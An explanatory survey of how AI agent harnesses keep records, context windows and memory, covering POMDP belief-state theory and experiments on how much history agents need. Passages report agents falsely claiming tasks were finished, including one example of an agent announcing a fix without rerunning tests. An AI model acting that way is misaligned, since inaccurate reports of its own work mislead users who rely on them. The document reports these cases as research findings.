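# What AI agents remember of their environment: records, windows and persistence across sessions

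## What an agent records and where it keeps it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by taking actions and reading their results. Most current agents rely on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. To run a program, click a button or edit a file, the model needs other software, which developers call the harness, to carry out what it writes. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven agent systems, most of them for coding, and adopted the definition that an agent is a model plus a harness.

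An agent's environment is whatever it acts on, such as a folder of code, a website, a desktop or a company's mail. The agent rarely sees all of it at once. A command prints some output and a screenshot shows one window, so the agent has to get the rest from what it saw and did earlier and what people told it. Designers make very different choices about which of this information to record and where to keep it.

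### The agent loop

Barbaste and colleagues found variations of one cycle in all eleven systems. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will read in the next call. This includes general instructions, a list of the available tools, the rules on file and network access, the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a final reply or a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its output to the context, and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies to the user without making another tool call.

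One pass through this loop is a turn. Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, a span that can include hundreds of tool calls. A session is one continuous run or conversation whose history the harness carries from call to call.

Mini-SWE-agent, a research system in Barbaste and colleagues' sample, implements the loop in about twenty lines of Python that query the model, execute the command, append the output to a list, and repeat. Nothing limits the list's length, so the loop works only until the list fills the context window, the largest amount of text and images a model can handle in one call, including its own output. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*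 (2026). Larger harnesses check for overflow. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests after every tool result whether the context has passed a threshold. If it has, the harness performs compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes.

Definitions of the harness differ in how much weight they give to this handling of context. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists it as one of four necessary parts, along with the loop, the tools, and controls such as limits and checks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats it as the harness's whole purpose, which is to give the model the context it needs at every step and nothing misleading. That may be too narrow as a general definition, since a spending limit is also part of a harness, but it is about right for the question of what an agent remembers, because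 of how model calls work.

### A model call retains nothing

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and an ordinary call doesn't change them, so the model keeps no record of the call after it ends. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. All continuity within a session therefore comes from what the harness resends, and by the hundredth turn the model has received the user's original request a hundred times.

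The model also has no separate memory against which to check the history it receives. Anthropic's interface lets developers write earlier replies themselves and present them as the model's, and the model then continues a conversation that never took place.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer to store the history on their servers. OpenAI has a conversation object that a developer can reuse across sessions and devices. In November 2026, Anthropic began testing "message threads", which let a harness send only the new messages. Neither service gives the model a memory of its own, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as input.

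Resending the context quickly becomes more expensive as a conversation grows. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the context holds 100,000 tokens after 100 turns, but the harness has submitted about five million in total. Providers reduce this expense with prompt caching, which saves the computation for the opening stretch of a context and reuses it when the next request starts with exactly the same text. Bolin reports that with caching, the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of with its square. But if something near the beginning changes, the model has to process everything after it again. Harness designers therefore have a financial reason to leave old records alone and add new ones at the end, even when an old record has become false.

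### Five kinds of record

An example helps to tell the records apart. A user asks an agent to repair a failing test in a code repository, the folder that holds a program's source files. A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as intended. The example is adapted from a worked case in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026), in which a check on login tokens uses "less than" where it should use "less than or equal to". The file names and the user's instruction to leave the test files alone were added for illustration.

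The observation record contains what the agent received from its environment, such as file contents, web pages, screenshots and error messages. The action record contains the agent's clicks, commands and tool calls, with their arguments. An interaction record combines the two in order, pairing each action with the observation that followed it. The communication record contains messages exchanged with people or other agents. The reasoning record, if one is kept, contains the model's written reasoning for its actions.

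| Record | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | User asks for the failing test to pass, with no changes to the test files | None | Agent reports a wrong comparison and says it is correcting it |
| Reasoning | Find out which test fails | The failure concerns the moment of expiry, so look at the expiry check | `<` leaves out the exact moment of expiry; `<=` includes it |
| Action | Run `pytest`, the test program | Open `auth/tokens.py` | Change `<` to `<=` in line 42 |
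| Observation | One failure: `test_valid_at_expiry` | Line 42 is `return now < expires_at` | File saved, one line changed |
| Interaction | Ran tests → one failure | Opened file → line 42 has `<` | Edited line 42 → file saved |

The interaction row deliberately repeats the two rows above it to keep commands together with their outputs. Without the outputs, it is unclear whether any of the commands worked, and file contents recorded without the commands don't show which version came first. Codex preserves the pairing with an identifier. In Bolin's sample data, the tool call and its output are separate items with the same call number.

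Researchers often combine all of this into one sequence. Upreti and colleagues write a run as τ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), where each a is an action and each o is whatever became available to the agent afterwards, including user messages and tool outputs. This is convenient for scoring a run, but it puts the user's ban on editing test files in the same category as a line of program output. Working systems usually distinguish more between the two. Codex labels each message with a role, which determines how much weight the content should have. System and developer instructions rank above the user's, which rank above the model's own earlier messages.

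Reasoning is the hardest of the five to access. In Bolin's sample, a reasoning item consists of a short readable summary and a block of encrypted text, which the harness returns to OpenAI's server with the next request. Anthropic's interface leaves the text of the model's thinking empty unless the developer asks for a summary. A developer can therefore store a reasoning record and send it back unchanged on every turn without being able to read it in full.

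### Context, memory and log

The same event can appear in several places. The context is what the model reads in the current call. Memory is what the agent can look up and bring into a context, such as a file of notes or a searchable database. A log is a record for people or monitoring software, and the agent need not read it. In the repository example, the log might hold the complete output of `pytest`, the context might hold a shortened version, and a notes file might record only that this project uses `pytest`.

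The simplest agents use the same object for history and context. In Mini-SWE-agent, one list of messages is both the record of what happened and the text the model reads. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, separates the two. Barbaste and colleagues found that it writes every event to a permanent log, one file per event, and builds the model's view of the history from that log. A developer can then change what the model sees without destroying the original record.

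Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar separation in a hosted service for long-running agents. The log, which Anthropic calls the "session" (a narrower sense of the word than usual), is stored outside the harness. It is append-only, so the harness can add events but not rewrite old ones. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The harness can also pull parts of the log back into the context, such as the few events before a particular action. Anthropic justifies this design by arguing that nobody can know in advance which details later turns will need, and that text removed from the context can be recovered only if it is stored elsewhere.

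That service uses one store as both log and memory. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that people can reconstruct a whole run from its log of model calls, tool calls and results. But the harness may trim or rearrange events before the model reads them, so the log alone does not establish what the model saw at a given turn.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the traffic between memory and action into two equations:

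aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input x and has a goal g. R retrieves what seems relevant from the memory M, and the policy π, usually the language model, chooses the action a. The environment then returns feedback o and perhaps a reward r, and U updates the memory. U may add, summarise, merge or delete entries. The two equations depend on each other, since the actions determine what goes into memory and the memory influences later actions. Du warns that one bad entry can therefore affect many later steps.

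The environment also stores the results of an agent's actions. After turn 3, `auth/tokens.py` contains the corrected comparison whether or not any record mentions it, and the agent can reopen the file to check. A sent email or a submitted web form may be harder to check.

### World model: the agent's current picture

"World model" has several meanings in AI research, and often refers to a network that predicts how an environment will change. Upreti and colleagues use it for the representation of task, environment, tools and self that an agent maintains as it works. In the sense relevant to records, which is close to theirs, a world model is what an agent currently takes to be true of its environment, whether it is stored as text, as numbers inside a network or as an explicit data structure.

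This is different from general knowledge. A model's weights encode a good deal about Python, test programs and how date comparisons usually go wrong, but they cannot encode that line 42 of this file now contains `<=`, or that nobody has run the tests since the edit. Those facts arose during the session, so the agent has them only if they are in its records or it looks again. Upreti and colleagues similarly place facts about the world in the weights, where they are "partly unreliable", and say that the agent's grasp of how its environment responds depends mostly on what the tools return.

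A record also differs from a world model because a record can be accurate but out of date. After turn 3, the context still contains the observation from turn 2 that line 42 contains `<`, which correctly describes what the agent saw. To know what the file contains now, the model has to combine that observation with the later edit. Codex deliberately keeps some outdated records in the context. Bolin explains that when the working folder changes during a session, the harness adds a message with the new folder and leaves the old message in place to protect the cache. The model then reads both messages and has to rely on the later one.

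Upreti and colleagues continue their repair story to show how this can fail. The agent runs the tests again after its edit and gets a different failure. It edits the file a second time, partly overwriting its first correction and bringing back the original `<`. Then it announces that it has fixed the test, without running it again. They attribute the mistake to the agent having no model of its own earlier edit. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the problem. A harness could have recorded the first edit perfectly, and the agent still acted on a picture of the file that did not include it. Du compares an agent's memory to a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the environment given everything the agent has seen and done so far. Few language-model agents compute anything like this.

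### Four choices that distinguish agents

Agents built on the same model can differ in what they record, what form the record takes, how long they keep it, and who can read or change it.

Even systems that keep a full history leave some things out. Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent in Barbaste and colleagues' sample, drops the model's thinking from the history it saves. OpenHands removes passwords and other secrets before it writes an event to its log.

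The form of a record determines what anyone can later do with it. People can read plain text, but it takes up room in the context window. Du notes that a store that represents each entry as a list of numbers can be searched for the most similar entry among millions, but not for what caused what. Du adds that a database supports structured queries if someone designs its tables first. When Codex compacts a long session, OpenAI's server returns an encrypted item that replaces the earlier conversation. The model can continue from this item, but the user can't read it.

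Records can last for minutes, days or indefinitely. Anthropic's message threads expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default and exempts conversation objects from that limit. The end of the session matters most for the agent's behaviour, because session-bound memory disappears then, while persistent memory, such as a notes file or a database, can affect what the agent does in later sessions. Codex maintains its own set of persistent memories.

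Du considers control over memory perhaps the most consequential choice and the one researchers discuss least. A designer can write fixed rules, such as summarizing after a set number of turns. Alternatively, the harness can give the model tools for storing and searching memory and let it decide when to use them, or developers can train the model to manage its memory. Providers can also restrict edits to the record. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's server rejects a request that includes the model's earlier reasoning if the developer has edited a message that came before that reasoning. A developer who wants to correct or shorten an old observation therefore has to drop the reasoning that followed it.

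## Why an agent needs a history, and how long a window is enough

An agent that could see the whole state of its environment at every step could choose its actions from what it saw, and would have little use for records of the past. An agent with only a partial view can't always tell apart situations that call for different actions. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) discusses a robot in a large office building with similar corridors. If the robot reacts only to what it currently sees, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same and can get stuck in an endless loop. Some randomness in its choices helps, but to act well it has to remember what it has done and seen.

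The mathematics of such problems is older than language-model agents, and few of these agents meet its assumptions. It is still the clearest account of why an agent needs a history, and it includes theorems on how much of that history an agent can drop.

### The decision problem

The standard framework is the partially observed (or "partially observable") Markov decision process, abbreviated POMDP. It has the following parts:

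- a set of states s, one of which is the true state of the environment at any moment
- a set of actions a
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s
- a set of observations o, and O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent receives o when action a has led to state s′
- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

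"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so an agent that saw the state could ignore the past. In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation o instead of the state s, so earlier steps still provide information about s. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, may therefore depend on every action and observation so far.

### Updating a belief

Instead of the full history, the agent can keep a belief state b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief b′ with Bayes' rule:

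b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts where the action would have led from each state the environment might have been in. The factor in front then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the others. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The action appears in both the prediction and the correction, so observations alone are not enough. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row. The third from the left is the goal, which the agent would recognise, and the other three look identical. The agent starts on one of those three, with equal probability, and tries to move east, which works 90% of the time. After two attempts it still hasn't seen the goal, and its belief that it is on the easternmost square has risen from 33% to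 74%. Every observation was the same, so the agent could reach this belief only by also taking its actions into account.

### A server that may be down

Suppose an agent looks after a server that is equally likely to be up or down. A status check is correct 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. The server stays as it is unless the agent restarts it. A restart has a 90% chance of repairing a server that is down, and it leaves a working one running.

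The first check reads "down", which raises the probability that the server is down from 50% to 80%. The second check also reads "down". The chance of two such readings is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the server is down and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is up. The probability that it is down is now 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

The agent restarts the server. There was a 6% chance that the server was already up, and a 94% chance that it was down, in which case the restart had a 90% chance of bringing it up. The server is now about 91% likely to be up. An agent that remembered both readings but not its own restart would still put the chance that the server is down at 94%, and would restart it again.

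| Event | Chance of "down", full record | Chance of "down", restart missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| First check reads "down" | 80% | 80% |
| Second check reads "down" | 94% | 94% |
| Agent restarts the server | 9% | 94% |
| Next check reads "up" | 3% | 80% |
| Or next check reads "down" | 29% | 98% |

The last two rows are alternatives, and they show that one new reading doesn't correct the mistake. Even after a correct "up", the agent without its action record considers the server 80% likely to be down, because it treats all three readings as evidence about a server that nobody touched. It needs three "up" readings in a row before it favours "up". An agent that lost the readings but kept the record of the restart would be less wrong here. Starting from 50%, it would put the server at 95% likely to be up, close to the correct 91%.

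### Why a belief can replace the history

A belief state is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic of the history. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further data about past actions or observations would add anything to what it knows about the current state. This is because the update formula uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. The expected reward of an action likewise depends only on the probabilities of the current states, so two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action. In the server example, a single "down" and the sequence "down, up, down" both give 80%, so the agent should act the same way after either.

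The agent needs the probabilities, not just the most likely state. The server is "probably down" whether the probability is 60% or 99%, but at 60% another check may be more useful than a restart.

The summary is sufficient only if T and O are right. If someone discovers that the status check was broken all morning, an agent that has kept only the figure 94% can't tell how much of it came from the bad readings. A person investigating a failure has the same problem, so a belief state may be enough for acting but doesn't replace a log.

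Belief states can also be hard to compute. The belief about one server is a single number, but a hundred servers that can each be up or down have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, about 10³⁰. Even when every probability is known, finding the best policy for a POMDP is computationally intractable in general. Many designers therefore let the agent act on a window of its most recent actions and observations instead.

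### When older events stop mattering

A window is safe if what happened before it no longer makes much difference. The usual condition for this is filter stability, where the "filter" is the procedure that updates the belief.

Two agents with different pasts might be 94% and 20% sure that a server is down, a gap of 74 percentage points. If both restart the server, their beliefs fall to about 9% and 2%, and the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size. If the next check reads "down", their beliefs rise to about 29% and 8%, and the gap widens to 22 points. Filter stability requires the gap to shrink over the whole step, including both the action and the observation.

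Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, define it as the condition that, when any two histories are extended with the same action and observation, the distance between the resulting beliefs is at most (1 − ρ) times what it was before, for some fixed ρ greater than 0. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all states. With two states, as here, that is the gap in percentage points between the probabilities the two beliefs assign to either state.

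If the condition holds, the influence of older events shrinks by at least the same factor at each step. For a window of m observations and the actions between them, Jordan and Kamgarpour give this bound, which they restate from earlier work:

|P(next observation | window) − P(next observation | full history)| ≤ (1 − ρ)^(m−1)

With a factor of 0.8 and a window of 10 steps, the agent's probability for any next observation differs from what the full history would give by at most 0.8⁹, or about 13.4 percentage points. With a window of 20 steps, the limit is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4 points.

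Small errors in prediction can add up to a larger loss of reward. Jordan and Kamgarpour bound the loss due to a window of m steps by 4(1 − ρ)^(m−1) / (1 − γ)². If γ is 0.9, which is equivalent to a 10% chance that the run ends after each step, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total lies between −10 and 10. With a window of 10 steps, the bound is about 54, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 20. The bound falls to 5.8 at 20 steps and below 1, a tenth of the best possible total, at 28. Longer tasks need a surprisingly small increase in the window. With γ at 0.99, the best possible total is 100, and a window of 39 steps keeps the loss below 10.

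Long windows make it harder for an agent to learn its policy from experience. With two possible readings and two actions (restarting or waiting), there are about 524,000 different windows of 10 steps and 550 billion of 20 steps. The amount of data that Jordan and Kamgarpour's method needs also grows exponentially with the length of the window.

### Where the result comes from

*Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) gave the first explicit rate linking the length of a window to the loss of performance. Earlier work by Yu and Bertsekas had shown that good finite-window policies exist for some problems, but not how long the window must be. The 2020 paper assumes that the designer knows the environment's probabilities. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021) drops that assumption and proves that an agent can learn a near-optimal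 policy by treating its window as if it were the state.

In the second paper the loss shrinks in proportion to αᴺ, where N is the length of the window and

α = (1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(O))

Each δ measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. δ(T) is high if, under every action, the environment tends to end up in the same place wherever it started. δ(O) is high if different states produce similar observations. The formula guarantees forgetting when α is below 1.

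Kara and Yüksel tested this on a machine that is either working or broken, with an unreliable sensor and a repair action. In one version α was 0.7. In two others it was above 1, so the formula guaranteed nothing, but the error still fell as the window grew. The formula gives no guarantee for the server example either. The server's state doesn't change while the agent waits, so δ(T) is 0 and α is 1.6. A window of ten checks would still work quite well, because a majority of them is right 97% of the time, whatever the agent believed beforehand.

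This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. According to *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), filter stability requires noisy observations, while Kara and Yüksel list informative observations as one of two routes to it. The first claim is about a gap that must shrink at every step and for every possible reading. One sharp reading can widen a small gap, as the "down" after the restart did, and noise limits that effect. On average over many readings, however, informative observations outweigh whatever the agent believed at the start.

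The bounds in the 2020 paper either held only for some discount factors or depended on an error term that nobody had shown to vanish. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs*, removed the restriction on discount factors and gave explicit conditions under which the error term shrinks geometrically. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, assume only that histories with the same last ℓ steps lead to beliefs within (1 − ρ)^ℓ of each other, so the gap no longer has to shrink at every step.

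Even where the conditions hold, the window length required for the guarantee can be far longer than an agent needs. Jordan and Kamgarpour's test environment has two hidden states and a probing action that reveals the true one 95% of the time. The state has a 5% chance of changing at each step. Their formula gives a ρ of only 0.0025, so matching the 1.4-point guarantee above would take a window of about 1,700 steps. Their experiments used windows of one to five steps, and for short windows the best policy was to probe once, act on the answer for a few steps and probe again.

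Shortened histories create a further difficulty when the agent has to respect a limit as well as earn a reward. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can satisfy a limit on cost when the designer evaluates it with shortened histories, yet violate that limit in the real environment. The paper's remedy is to plan with a stricter limit. With γ at 0.9 and a factor of 0.8, a designer who wants the total cost to stay below 3, out of a possible 10, would have to plan for a limit of 0.7 with a 20-step window, or 2.75 with a 30-step window.

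### Facts that appear only once

All of these results assume that the environment gradually makes old information irrelevant. Jordan and Kamgarpour guarantee this by requiring that any state can follow any other in one step and that any observation can occur in any state. They write that without some forgetting of this kind, a guarantee for finite windows "seems hopeless".

If a fact appears once and is never repeated, an agent may need a window as long as the whole run to use it. The T-shaped maze described in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) is an example. The agent sees at the first step which of two places is the goal, walks down a long corridor where nothing repeats the clue, and has to turn the right way at the end. *Memo* (2025) notes that the corridor can be made any length, for example 10,000 steps. At that length, an agent with a window of 9,000 steps has lost the clue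 when it reaches the junction and can only guess. Two agents that saw opposite clues should disagree completely all the way down the corridor, so the gap between their beliefs never shrinks and ρ is 0.

The maze doesn't require a large memory, though. The correct belief state is a single item, "left" or "right", and an agent that remembered it could forget everything else. The failure comes from the rule of keeping whatever is most recent.

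In the repair example from the previous section, the user's ban on editing the test files is like the clue. It arrives at turn 1, and no file or test output mentions it again. Once the window has moved past turn 1, the agent sees no sign of the ban.

### How far this applies to language-model agents

Huang and colleagues note that researchers now model AI agents as partially observed problems. The description fits, but the theorems are harder to apply. An exact belief update requires T and O, and nobody has a table of the probability that a given edit will break a given test. *PABU* (2026) makes the same point and adds that standard language-model agents therefore act on their full history. A developer also can't use the window bounds to calculate a safe number of turns without knowing ρ.

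Software environments also often lack the forgetting that the theorems need, because actions such as deleting a file or sending an email have lasting effects. In addition, the theorems give window length in steps, not tokens. One 50,000-token test log takes up as much room as fifty ordinary 1,000-token turns, so the number of past steps that fit can change abruptly.

Some researchers try to supply the missing probabilities. *Belief at Risk* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each hidden state is after an observation, and gives the estimates less weight to limit overconfidence. The designer still has to list the possible states in advance, which is easy for a server but hard for a code repository. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) updates the belief in separate software and passes the result to the model.

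Language models can't reliably do this calculation themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested them in a range of scenarios and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. An agent could therefore have both readings and the restart in its context and still misjudge the server.

Keeping the full history prevents errors caused by discarding information, which is why *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "sufficient by construction". But the model then has to find the relevant facts again at every call, in a text that keeps growing. If the harness replaces the history with a summary, the agent's belief can be no better than the summary allows. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) formalizes the distinction between belief based on the full history and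 belief based on a summary.

*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how much history a language model needs. It examines whether the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, can be used to predict when its history needs compressing or when it needs earlier information again. About 26% of the full context preserved most of the accuracy of these predictions. Because the study measured memory decisions rather than success at tasks, this doesn't show that an agent could discard the other 74%. Recent context alone was not enough and had to be supplemented with selected older evidence, much as the T-maze would suggest.

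## Which observations and actions are kept during a task

An agent that works through a screen builds up history quickly because almost every click produces another screenshot. Most such agents drop part of that history during the task. The theory in the previous section gives no usable figure for how many past steps these agents need, but several research groups have measured this by running the same tasks with different amounts of history.

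### Why screenshots go first

Observations take up far more room than actions. In *SecAgent*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a small phone agent for which an action takes a handful of tokens and a screenshot takes hundreds. Desktop screens are larger, and *ReVision* (2026) reports an average of 2,769 patches per screenshot on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a Linux desktop. A vision model divides an image into small squares called patches and processes them much as it does tokens. Twenty screenshots at that size come to about 55,000 patches. On OSWorld, 56% of the patches in a screenshot are redundant given the previous screenshot.

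Dropping old images and keeping the text of the actions saves most of the space, but how much information is lost depends on what the text contains. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the records of an agent that adds two folders to a code editor. When the editor asks whether to trust the folders' authors, the agent writes one sentence about clicking the "Yes, I trust the authors" button, followed by a call that clicks at position (596, 627). Without the screenshot, only the sentence still makes sense. Xie and colleagues object to agents that keep only raw actions for the same reason.

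The results of actions can also be lost. In the same example, the agent adds the folders with a software tool, which returns a text message confirming success. The click returns no text, so its effect is visible only in the next screenshot. If the harness later drops that screenshot, the interaction record contains the action but not its outcome, unless the agent wrote down what happened.

### What the model reads at one turn

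*SEAM* (2026), a safety evaluation of computer-use agents, describes a typical arrangement, which it applies to recent models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol. At turn 10, for example, the model reads the following in addition to its instructions:

- the text history of turns 1 to 9, which contains the agent's own replies and actions and the environment's feedback
- the screenshots from turns 8 and 9
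- the current screenshot, on which the harness has drawn a tag next to each button, link or text field
- the address of the current page and a list of the tagged controls

The harness does not send the model its reasoning from earlier turns. The list covers only controls, so the model sees the body of an email or a client's record only as part of an image. A sentence that was on the screen at turn 3 is still visible to the model at turn 5 but gone at turn 6, unless the agent copied it into a reply.

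The harness in *CUA-Lite* (2026) gives a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the full text history but only the current screenshot. The harness in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) has a tool for writing notes, so the agent can save a figure from a spreadsheet before it switches to another document.

### Earlier pages in web tasks

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, tested how useful earlier pages are to agents on WorkArena, a set of 330 office tasks such as ordering items, filling in forms and sorting lists. The agents had at most 15 steps per task and saw each page as an accessibility tree, a compact text outline mostly of the page's controls. The researchers gave them either no earlier pages, the last four or the last nine. In another version, the harness included the nine earlier steps only as the characters that differed from one page to the next.

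The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The settings in brackets control how much the model reasons before it acts. The averages cover the nine rows above them.

| Model | No earlier pages | 4 pages | 9 pages | 9 steps, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 49.1 | 53.0 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.7 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |
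| Gemini 2.5 Flash (16,384 tokens) | 45.5 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (128 tokens) | 28.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7 | 49.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (low) | 33.6 | 37.6 | 40.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b (low) | 20.0 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| Average | 40.6 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 44.3 |
| Input tokens per step, GPT-5.1 (high) | 6,720 | 26,184 | 39,011 | 13,670 |

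Keeping four earlier pages helped in all nine settings. GPT-5.1 at high effort completed about 10 more tasks out of 330, which on its own could be chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash with a very small reasoning budget completed about 36 more. Going from four pages to nine added almost nothing on average.

To find out why history helped, Enomoto and colleagues counted how often an agent took exactly the same action twice in a row. Settings with less repetition had higher success rates, and adding earlier pages tended to reduce repetition, particularly when the model had few thinking tokens. This is a correlation, but there is a plausible mechanism. If a click changes nothing visible, an agent without history receives almost the same input as before and is likely to click again. With an earlier page and action in view, it can tell that it has already tried that click.

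Storing only the changes cut the input to about a third and kept most of the benefit. It did better than storing nine full pages in four settings, worse in four and equally well in one. Gemini with the small thinking budget lost the most, falling from 39.4% to 33.3%. The model has to work out what the rest of each earlier page looked like from a list of changes, which may be hard with a small thinking budget. But the list also shows the effect of each action directly, which may be why o3-mini did better with changes than with full pages.

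A more detailed view of the current page helped the stronger models more than any number of earlier pages did. GPT-5.1 at high effort completed 73.3% of the tasks when it was given the page's full HTML instead of the outline, and no history, using about 57,000 tokens per step. With the same change, the smaller gpt-oss-20b, also at high effort, fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, partly because it tried to use page elements that didn't exist. Enomoto and colleagues did not combine full HTML with earlier pages, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

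### From endless loops to false success

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) ran a similar experiment with screenshots. They tested four open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor: OpenCUA-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The agents attempted 361 OSWorld tasks and saw only the screen.

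| Past screenshots | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 18% |
| 1 | about 25% |
| 4 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 27.2% |

A single past screenshot brought most of the improvement. Without one, the agents often got stuck in loops. In one example, an agent without past screenshots kept clicking the same menu items, but it completed the task when given four. The drop between four and eight screenshots is about five tasks out of 361, so it more likely means that the gains had ended than that eight screenshots do harm.

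Lee and Choi then looked at how runs of the larger Qwen3-VL model failed with a limit of 15 steps. Some runs reached the limit with the task unfinished. In others, the agent said it had finished when it hadn't. As the history grew, running out of steps became less common and false claims of completion became more common.

This makes sense if avoiding loops and recognising a finished task are separate abilities. Past screenshots help an agent see that it has already opened a menu, so it moves on and finishes its plan. They don't show whether the plan was right or whether the final document meets the request. Raising the limit from 15 steps to as many as 100 barely improved success for most of the models, and with the larger Qwen3-VL it again replaced stalled runs with false claims of success. This can be worse for users, who can easily see that a stalled run is unfinished but have to check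 the result to notice a false success.

### One past screen and a short note

Xie and colleagues found the same early gain on phones. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters and graded each of its actions against human-annotated answers in 390 tasks from Chinese phone apps. The share of correct actions rose from 85.3% with no past steps to 94.8% with one past screenshot and action.

The share of tasks with every action correct doubled, from 36.2% to 72.8%. Tasks averaged 6.6 steps, so small gains in accuracy per step compound: 0.853^6.6 is about 0.35, and 0.948^6.6 is about 0.70. Going from one past step to five raised the share only to 74.1%, while the input grew from 2,239 tokens to 3,642.

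One past step was enough partly because the agent also kept a short note of what it had done, such as the labels it had clicked and the words it had typed. With one past step, the agent got 72.8% of tasks fully right with the note and only 56.4% without it. The note added an average of 68 tokens to the input. An agent with five past steps and no note did about as well (73.0%) but needed over 50% more tokens. In these short tasks, then, a short note could replace the older screens. The next section covers summaries of the much longer histories of coding agents.

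### Folding screenshots ten at a time

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a much larger agent, with 397 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen team and its partner XLANG Lab. It receives only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. It keeps up to 20 screenshots, along with the text of all its earlier reasoning and actions.

The obvious way to enforce such a limit is a sliding window, which drops the oldest screenshot whenever a new one arrives. This defeats prompt caching, because once the window is full, an old part of the request changes at every turn.

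Qwen-CUA's harness instead removes screenshots in blocks of ten. When more than 20 screenshots are visible, it replaces the ten oldest with a fixed text placeholder, a step the developers call folding. It then leaves the older part of the request unchanged until the number exceeds 20 again. The table illustrates the procedure and compares the number of images the model has to process at each turn, assuming the cache holds everything up to the first change.

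| Turn | Folded screenshots | Visible screenshots | Images to process, with folding | Images to process, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 1–20 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 1–10 | 11–21 | 11 | 20 |
| 22 | 1–10 | 11–22 | 1 | 20 |
| 30 | 1–10 | 11–30 | 1 | 20 |
| 31 | 1–20 | 21–31 | 11 | 20 |

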